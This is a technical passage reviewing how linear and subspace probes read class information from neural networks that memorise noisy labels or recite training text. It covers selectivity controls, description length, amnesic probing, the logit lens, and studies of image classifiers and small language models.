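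In Ketha and Ramaswamy's ResNet-18, by contrast, logistic regression did not follow the network in this way. The networks differed in several ways; for example, Sharon and Dar randomly altered the training images and trained for much longer.

### Is overfitting inevitable?

A probe's accuracy can fall during training because the probe overfits or because the layer itself gets worse. Comparing two linear probes on the same layer helps to separate these explanations. At high corruption and late in training, VeLPIC was almost always more accurate than logistic regression. Both probes are linear, so logistic regression could have had the same weights as VeLPIC, but minimising the loss produced worse ones. The layer therefore still separated the classes better than logistic regression's accuracy suggested.

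Ketha and Ramaswamy's speculative explanation is that logistic regression is optimised to fit the corrupted training labels, which can conflict with doing well on correctly labelled new images. MASC and VeLPIC use the same labels to form groups but are not optimised for training accuracy.

The theory of class averages and the results of Liu and colleagues support this explanation for VeLPIC. The explanation fits MASC less well, because MASC can reproduce almost all the corrupted labels on some layers and still classify new images better than the network. MASC's success must therefore depend on more than avoiding the wrong labels.

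Whether a probe overfits on a memorising network therefore depends partly on how it is fitted. The standard linear probe lost accuracy on new images as the network memorised, on some layers of most of these networks. Probes built from class averages or leading directions often kept much of the accuracy that the network lost, so a probe on a memorising network need not overfit. These probes were not always the best choice, however, as Ketha and Ramaswamy had already found on finished networks.

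Even logistic regression can avoid overfitting, because a strong enough penalty makes it close to a class-average probe. But this can reduce accuracy when the labels are good. On one of the standard datasets that van Rooyen and colleagues tested, the class-average classifier misclassified 19% of new examples when trained on correct labels, compared with 5% for the classifier trained with the hinge loss. With 20% of the labels flipped, the class-average classifier's error stayed at 19%, while the hinge-loss classifier's rose to 21%.

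## How much comes from the trained layer and how much from the probe

A probe may classify new digits correctly from a hidden layer for reasons other than the network's training. The digits may already be easy to tell apart from their pixels, or the probe may have learned the classes from its own labels. Researchers separate these explanations by running the same probe on the raw input, on an untrained copy of the network, or with meaningless labels. These controls change the interpretation of the 2026 results because MASC, the subspace probe, is more accurate than most memorising networks even when it runs on a network with random weights.

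### The input and the untrained copy

For the perceptrons, Ketha and Ramaswamy also ran MASC directly on the pixels. In most cases, its accuracy fell from the pixels to the first hidden layer, which has only 128 features, and rose again in later layers. On an MNIST perceptron trained with Adam at 40% label corruption, MASC reached about 95% on new digits, higher than on the pixels and well above the network's own 76.8%. They report no pixel baseline for the convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, so we can't tell how much of MASC's accuracy on those networks the pixels alone would give.

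An untrained copy has the same architecture as the trained network but keeps its random starting weights. It is a stricter control than the pixels because MASC tends to do best on layers with many features, and each untrained layer has as many features as its trained counterpart. Each unit in the first layer computes a random weighted sum of the pixels, so similar images still get similar activations. Alain and Bengio had already shown with probes that a few random layers can make MNIST digits easier to separate.

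### Control tasks and selectivity

Random labels can test how much a probe learns by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built such a test for language models. The real task was to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "noun" or "adjective". For the control task, they drew one tag at random for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word. Grammar and context are then no help, so the probe has to recognise the word and remember its tag. Because words recur, Hewitt and Liang could score the probe on new sentences. They defined

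selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

The table gives their results on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
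| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding 1,000 hidden units raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, didn't help. A probe that memorises which tag goes with which word can apply those pairings to new sentences, so it isn't overfitting in the usual sense. It can have a low test error and still reveal little about the layer.

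Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe's selectivity was 20.6 on an untrained contextual layer and 31.4 on ELMo's second trained layer. Its accuracy was 96.3% and 96.6% respectively, which alone would suggest that training added almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained layer relied more on recognising individual words.

Photographs don't recur as words do, so a probe trained on a random label for each image can be tested only on its training images. Ketha and Ramaswamy's experiment comes closest to a control task, because it fits probes with corrupted labels to networks trained on clean ones. By that test, MASC was unselective on both AlexNets, but it was often at least as accurate as the networks on new images. A probe with low selectivity could have memorised its labels, but low selectivity doesn't show that memorising made it less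 accurate.

Control tasks also assume that only the probe can have learned the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this assumption after testing a method that prompts the language model itself. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective one tested, although the paper's other evidence suggested otherwise. In a memorising network, the assumption is false for the labels the network was trained on, so the experimenter must draw new random labels.

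The control also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from a language model's written-out reasoning to predict whether inserting them into another run would succeed. Success depended partly on the position in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes on the main layers scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

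### Whether a probe should be simple

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode a property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had argued that this is the wrong way to choose a probe. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations R hold about a label T, the quantity to estimate is

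I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

A probe's expected cross-entropy on new examples can't be lower than H(T|R), so subtracting that cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T. The most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, and using a simple probe that misses some of that information only loosens it. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorising, which is part of knowing a language.

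Their argument leads to the awkward conclusion, which they accept, that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about what the network had done. By the data processing inequality, a layer holds no more information about a label than the input does, and it holds exactly as much if every input produces different activations.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model that represents words in context, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. They estimated that BERT held more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and less in the other six. In theory, BERT's vectors can't hold less information than fixed word vectors, so the negative estimates must come from the difficulty of training the probes. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's advantage was at most 12%. They conclude that researchers need a better definition of how easy information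 is to extract.

For memorising networks, too, the useful question is how well a given kind of probe can recover the digit from a limited number of noisy labels. Choosing the most accurate probe doesn't favour probes that fit the noise, because the bound depends on performance on new examples.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction in bits. Imagine that two people have the activations for every example, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. She sends a small first block at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. Both then train identical probes on that block and use the predicted probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain after each block until she has sent everything. The total length is

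L = t₁ log₂ K − [the sum of log₂ p(label | activations) over all later labels]

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, and each probability p comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks. A label adds one bit to the code if the probe gives it a probability of one half, and almost nothing if the probability is close to one. The code is short when the probe can learn the rule from a few examples.

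Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. Lengths are in kilobits. Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, without context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
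| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on this layer with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

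Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech experiment, replacing the weights of ELMo's contextual layers with random ones lowered probe accuracy on the first of these layers from 97.8% to 95.7%, but increased description length by about half, from 192 to 294 kilobits.

On a memorising network, this measure would need images the network hasn't trained on, for the same reason as Montavon and colleagues' cross-validation. If the last layer already groups the training images by their wrong labels, those labels will have a short code. The labels to send should also be the true ones, because knowing every image's true class would hardly shorten the code for heavily corrupted labels.

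### The 2026 probes on untrained networks

Ketha and Ramaswamy also built MASC on untrained copies of their networks, using the same corrupted labels. The copies classified images no better than chance. Yet at corruption degrees above about 20%, MASC on an untrained copy was more accurate on new images than the trained, memorising network.

We need to compare the same probe on the network before and after training to measure what training added. In Ketha and Ramaswamy's first paper, MASC usually did better on at least one trained layer than on an untrained one. The exceptions were the MNIST perceptron and AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 80% corruption, and the convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST at 100%. Their second paper compares the best trained layer with the best untrained layer, and adds the CIFAR-10 perceptron at 80% and AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 60% to the exceptions.

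One of the largest gains in the first paper, 51 percentage points, came from the MNIST perceptron at 80% label corruption. MASC did even better on the untrained perceptron, so none of that gain is evidence that the network had learned to separate digits.

The perceptron may still have learned useful features. An untrained layer's activations can't depend on the wrong labels, so the comparison combines the benefit of any useful features the network learned with the harm from the noise it memorised. Two other results suggest that the perceptron did learn useful features. When Ketha and Ramaswamy built MASC from true labels, at least one layer of every memorising network they tested beat its untrained counterpart. VeLPIC, which keeps one direction per class, also did better on the trained perceptron than on the untrained one, even with corrupted labels. The same was true of every other network,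 except AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 80% corruption.

However, training doesn't always make more class information available to a probe. In Anagnostidis and colleagues' experiments with random labels and no augmentation, it usually made less available. They compared only the encoder's output, whereas Ketha and Ramaswamy looked for an improvement at any of several layers.

In most of Ketha and Ramaswamy's networks, MASC's accuracy began well above chance and then improved along with the network's during the first epochs, so training did make the layers more useful at that stage. In ResNet-18, however, MASC's accuracy on the two earliest layers tested changed little from before training to the end.

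At higher corruption degrees, MASC on these two layers of the untrained network beat the network's best test accuracy. MASC's large advantage over the fully trained ResNet-18 therefore comes mostly from the images, the architecture and the probe. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that the large number of features in these layers may contribute.

The main comparison between probe and network still holds after these controls. The network's output made poor use of at least one layer, whether training or random weights made that layer useful. The results also still show that a probe trained on corrupted labels need not overfit badly. But the probe's gain over the network doesn't measure how much the network learned, and greatly overstates it in ResNet-18 and the MNIST perceptron at 80% corruption.

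### Readable information and used information

A network may not use everything that a probe can read from its layers. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing information from BERT's activations. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new probe could do little better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

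A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for guessing the more common answer. Removing this information from BERT did not reduce its accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Removing detailed parts of speech, which a probe could read with 89.50% accuracy, cut BERT's accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removal reduced BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

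Removing many directions can damage a network whatever they encode. For detailed parts of speech, removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy to 56.47%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removal did more damage than the original method in two of three cases. This didn't happen with two more precise methods.

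Ketha and Ramaswamy intervened in the opposite way. Instead of removing information, they changed the output layer so that it would use what VeLPIC had found. Let v_c be VeLPIC's direction for class c in the last hidden layer. They replaced the output weights W and constants b with

W = [v₁ v₂ … v_K]ᵀ, b = 0

The score for class c is then

z_c = v_c · h

where h is the activation vector of the last hidden layer. VeLPIC picks the class with the largest of these dot products, and softmax doesn't change their order, so the edited network makes exactly the same predictions as VeLPIC on that layer. In the MNIST perceptron, the edit replaces less than 0.4% of the parameters. It needs no further training and no correct labels.

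In most of the networks, the edit immediately improved accuracy on new images at every epoch in the later part of training. ResNet-18 was the main exception, and at lower corruption degrees the edit reduced its accuracy. No probe on ResNet-18's later layers was more accurate than the network itself, so there was no better classifier to copy into the output. MASC succeeded on the earliest layers, but the edit couldn't use that result because the output weights act only on the last hidden layer and can't reproduce MASC's squared terms.

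Ketha and Ramaswamy also made the edit after 40 epochs and then trained the networks on the corrupted labels for another 60. Accuracy typically jumped and then declined, though usually not as far as without the edit. The convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST kept most of the improvement at low and moderate corruption. The CIFAR-10 perceptron at 80% corruption ended up worse than it did without the edit. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

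The successful edits show that the last hidden layer contained enough information for better predictions, and that a linear output layer constructed using only the corrupted labels could have made them. They don't show that the original network was using VeLPIC's directions. Testing that would require removing those directions from the activations, keeping the original output weights, and checking whether the predictions changed more than after removing random directions.

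A successful edit also doesn't show that training put the information there. The same replacement would make an untrained network predict what VeLPIC predicts when applied to that network's random last layer, even though the network's original output had never used that information for classification.

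## Language models that have memorised

Language models can memorise wrong labels, as image classifiers do, and they can also recite passages of their training text. These two kinds of memorising need different probes, because only a mislabelled example has a separate correct label. A probe can test whether a layer still encodes that label, but for recited passages it can only distinguish memorised text from other text.

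### Wrong answers to sums and two-step questions

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on two tasks with known rules. One model added pairs of four-digit numbers, and the other answered two-step questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" using facts from its training text. If Adam's mentor is Drew and Drew has a crush on Helen, the answer is Helen. In the main experiments, 5% of the training questions had a random wrong answer (2,000 of the 40,000 sums and 320 of the 6,400 two-step questions).

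By the end of training, the models gave nearly all the wrong answers they had been trained on, but they still answered nearly all new questions correctly. This makes them different from the image classifiers called memorising networks, which also do badly on new examples. The noise was much lighter here, and Du and colleagues expect accuracy on new questions to collapse if the noise increases. The memorised questions are the interesting cases, because a model that gives a memorised wrong answer may still compute the right one.

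To find out, they scored three sets of answers:

- **Mem-Noisy:** the mislabelled training questions, scored against their wrong answers. For 3012 + 2473, this might be 7143.
- **Mem-Corrected:** the same questions, scored against the true answers, here 5485. The model never saw these answers in training.
- **Validation:** new questions, scored against their true answers.

On the sums, accuracy on Mem-Corrected reached about 100% by step 4,000 of training. After step 5,000 it fell, while accuracy on Mem-Noisy rose. Arpit and colleagues had found the same order in image classifiers, which learned shared patterns first and exceptions later.

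### Linear probes and the logit lens

Du and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the first token of the answer, which is the leading digit of a sum or a person's name. They trained separate probes for each of the three sets, using 80% of the set's questions for training and the other 20% for testing.

A linear probe can learn part of the addition task by itself. If the layer holds the two leading digits, the probe can learn that 1 and 7 add up to 8. This gives the right leading digit when nothing carries over from the hundreds, which is about half the time. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) had the same problem. Its probes recovered correct answers when the model's own answers were wrong, but they might have been doing the arithmetic themselves.

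For the sums, Du and colleagues therefore added the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, which has the same length throughout the model. This makes it possible to apply the model's output weights to any layer:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream after the chosen layer, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is its output matrix. The lens has no weights of its own to train, so it can't overfit or learn to add. But it can miss information that a layer holds in a form the output matrix doesn't decode, so a low score is weak evidence that the information is absent.

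On the memorised sums, the lens recovered the correct leading digit about 50% of the time at the second-to-last layer, and the memorised wrong digit about 10% of the time. At the last layer, it recovered the correct digit about 0% of the time and the wrong one about 100%. The model had worked towards the true sum and then replaced it. Adding the leading digits without the carry would also give the correct digit about 50% of the time, so the earlier layer may hold only a partial sum. Du and colleagues found the same two stages when they trained a larger architecture, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from scratch on the sums.

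On the two-step questions, a linear probe at layer 5 of 8 recovered the correct answer for just over 30% of the memorised questions, compared with 5% for guessing. The probe could have learned some of these answers from its own training data. Each answer depends only on the person in the middle (Drew, in the example) and the second relation. There are just 400 such pairs, and almost half of the test questions should share their pair with one of the probe's training questions. Du and colleagues consider the task safe from this problem because the test questions never appear in the probe's training data, but different questions can still share a pair.

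Even then, the layer would have to encode the intermediate person, whom the question doesn't name. Du and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by removing the directions from which a linear probe could identify that person, much as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. The model became worse at reproducing its memorised wrong answers, especially when they removed them at layer 2. The model could look up a wrong answer without identifying Adam's mentor, so its memorised answers had come to depend on its ordinary reasoning.

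Another experiment on the sums shows how little memorisation can change a model. Du and colleagues compared the finished model with a copy saved before it had memorised anything. For 3536 + 4028, which the finished model had learned to answer with 6108, the most influential unit's activation was 2.07 in the early copy and 0.18 in the finished model. The unit's response to most other sums was similar in both. When the researchers put the early copy's feedforward activations into the finished model, the finished model lost much of its ability to reproduce the wrong answers, and its accuracy on new sums rose to 100%.

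### Wrong labels in pretrained models

Those models learned a single task from scratch. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) fine-tuned four pretrained 12-layer language models on 12 classification tasks, with 15% of the labels wrong. At every layer, they trained one probe on the original labels and another on the noisy labels, then applied both to the mislabelled examples. They looked for the layer at which the noisy-label probe overtook the original-label probe by ten percentage points.

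The layer at which the wrong labels took over varied with the task, and tended to be later in models that did better on new examples (rank correlation 0.61). On every task, replacing the bottom six layers with those of a model trained on correct labels kept the mislabelled examples from moving towards their wrong class, while replacing the top six did so on only a few tasks. This agrees better with Maini and colleagues' finding that memorisation is spread through image networks than with the studies that place it in the last layers.

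Dankers and Titov also tested whether probes can locate memorisation. They built models in which only two known layers could have learned the wrong labels, and trained probes to tell mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones. The layer with the largest jump in probe score was one of those two only just over 60% of the time.

Heavier label noise lowers accuracy more. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), flipping 40% of the labels on positive and negative reviews cut the accuracy of Qwen2-0.5B from 94.4% to 57.7%, close to the 60% of labels that were still correct. The accuracy of Llama-2-7B fell only from 94.1% to 85.1%. The early layers stayed similar to those of models trained on correct labels, and the later ones generally changed more. The study doesn't report how many of the flipped labels the models reproduced, so memorising may not fully explain the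 lost accuracy.

### Probes for recited text

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found that a linear probe could separate any one memorised text from a paraphrase with 100% accuracy, from the difference in wording alone. They therefore tested whether a probe trained on several memorised texts could identify one that was not in its training data.

Their texts included software licences, standard lines of Python and the "lorem ipsum" filler text. For each, they wrote a paraphrase in the same style that the model could not recite. They made 24 versions of every text by putting a different neutral opening in front of each. They then trained a logistic regression probe on all the texts but one and tested it on the one left out and its paraphrase, repeating this for every text and layer.

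They compared the result with two baselines. In the first they shuffled the probe's training labels, a relative of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. In the second they trained the probe to separate the paraphrases from a second set of paraphrases. The model had memorised neither set, so this baseline measures how easily a probe can tell two groups of similar texts apart for other reasons. The memorisation gap at each layer is

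gap = accuracy on memorised texts against paraphrases − accuracy on paraphrases against paraphrases

| Model | Shuffled labels | Two sets of paraphrases, middle layers | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | +0.347 | +0.537 |
| GPT-2 Medium | about 0.5 | about 0.7 | +0.191 | +0.449 |
| Mistral-7B | about 0.5 | about 0.8 | +0.297 | +0.471 |

A study with only the first baseline would have counted all probe accuracy above 0.5 as memorisation. But in the middle layers of Mistral-7B, a probe can score about 0.3 above that without any memorised text.

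The second baseline doesn't remove every difference besides memorisation. Rupa and Andy ran the same test on an untrained Pythia-70M, which can't have memorised anything, and still got an average gap of +0.188, more than half the trained model's gap of +0.323 on the same seven texts. One possible reason is the wording of the paraphrases. The MIT licence grants permission, but both of its paraphrases deny it, so the originals may differ from both sets of paraphrases in ways that the two sets don't differ from each other.

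The deeper layers provide better evidence of memorisation. The untrained model's gap peaked at +0.327 in the first layer and fell to −0.042 in the last, while the trained model's peaked at +0.643 in the fourth and was still +0.241 in the last. But wording also matters in those layers. When Rupa and Andy matched the vocabulary of memorised and unmemorised continuations, the probe's held-out accuracy was between 0.59 and 0.73.

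The direction the probe finds also seems to matter little for reciting memorised text. Removing it from the fourth layer of Pythia-70M cut the gap at that layer from +0.643 to +0.161, but lowered the typical probability of each memorised token by at most 11%.

### When recited text becomes readable

The logit lens can be used to examine recited text without a probe. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, applied it to open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens, produced exactly the next 32. The probability of the output token rose slowly through the early layers and sharply near the end for both memorised and unmemorised passages, so the late rise is not a sign of memorisation. Memorised tokens did have higher probabilities in the later layers, often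 by more than 0.5, but some difference is inevitable when the memorised passages are chosen because the model predicts them perfectly.

For the memorised sums, the wrong answers appeared in the lens only at the last layer, but any output normally appears late. The earlier appearance of the correct answers is more informative.

Recited text also follows a different order during training. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed passages that Pythia models can recite after training in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. In the one-billion-parameter model, the loss on these passages separated from the loss on other text within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model predicted more than 80% of their tokens correctly, while its score on a test of basic grammar was only just levelling off. The model therefore memorised the passages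 while or before it learned general patterns. A likely reason is that a licence, unlike a wrong sum, doesn't contradict anything else the model is learning.

### Few examples and many features

Several of these probes have more features than training examples, which brings back the worry about overfitting.

| Probe | Features, d | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised sums | 256 | 1,600 |
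| Memorised two-step questions | 256 | 256 |
| Recited text, Pythia-70M | 512 | 336, from 14 texts |
| Recited text, GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 288, from 12 texts |
| Recited text, Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 192, from 8 texts |

By Cover's count, every probe in the table except the first could fit any labels if its examples were in general position, so their training accuracy is uninformative. But both groups scored their probes on held-out examples, where fitting noise tends to lower the score. The 30% on the two-step questions may therefore understate how much a better-fitted linear probe could recover. Overfitting also makes one comparison unfair, because the probe for new two-step questions had 1,280 training examples, five times as many as the probe for memorised ones. This difference could be part of the reason correct answers became readable earlier for new questions.

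Small test sets are a separate problem. The two-step probe had 64 test questions, so 30% is about 19 correct answers, too many to be luck when guessing would give about three. For recited text, the 24 versions of each passage are nearly copies, so the effective sample is five to eight memorised passages and their paraphrases. Leaving out one passage at a time gave average gaps from +0.095 to +0.250 in GPT-2 Medium.

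With so few passages, the scoring method matters a great deal. In their tests of methods for removing memorised text, Rupa and Andy sometimes reversed the predictions of a probe that was wrong more often than right, since anyone using it could do the same, and took the best score from five layers. Under those rules, probes for shuffled labels on Pythia-70M scored 0.929 or more about one time in twenty. The average gaps are calculated without reversing predictions or picking the best layer.

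Rupa and Andy also repeated the main test on Pythia-70M with 30 passages taken directly from its training data. At the third layer, accuracy reached 0.965 and the gap was +0.413. Chance is unlikely to explain this. However, 28 of the 30 passages came from GitHub, and the group had chosen the passages because the model predicted 98% of their tokens correctly, compared with 35% for the control passages. Some of them may just be easy to predict, and a probe could detect that without detecting memorisation.
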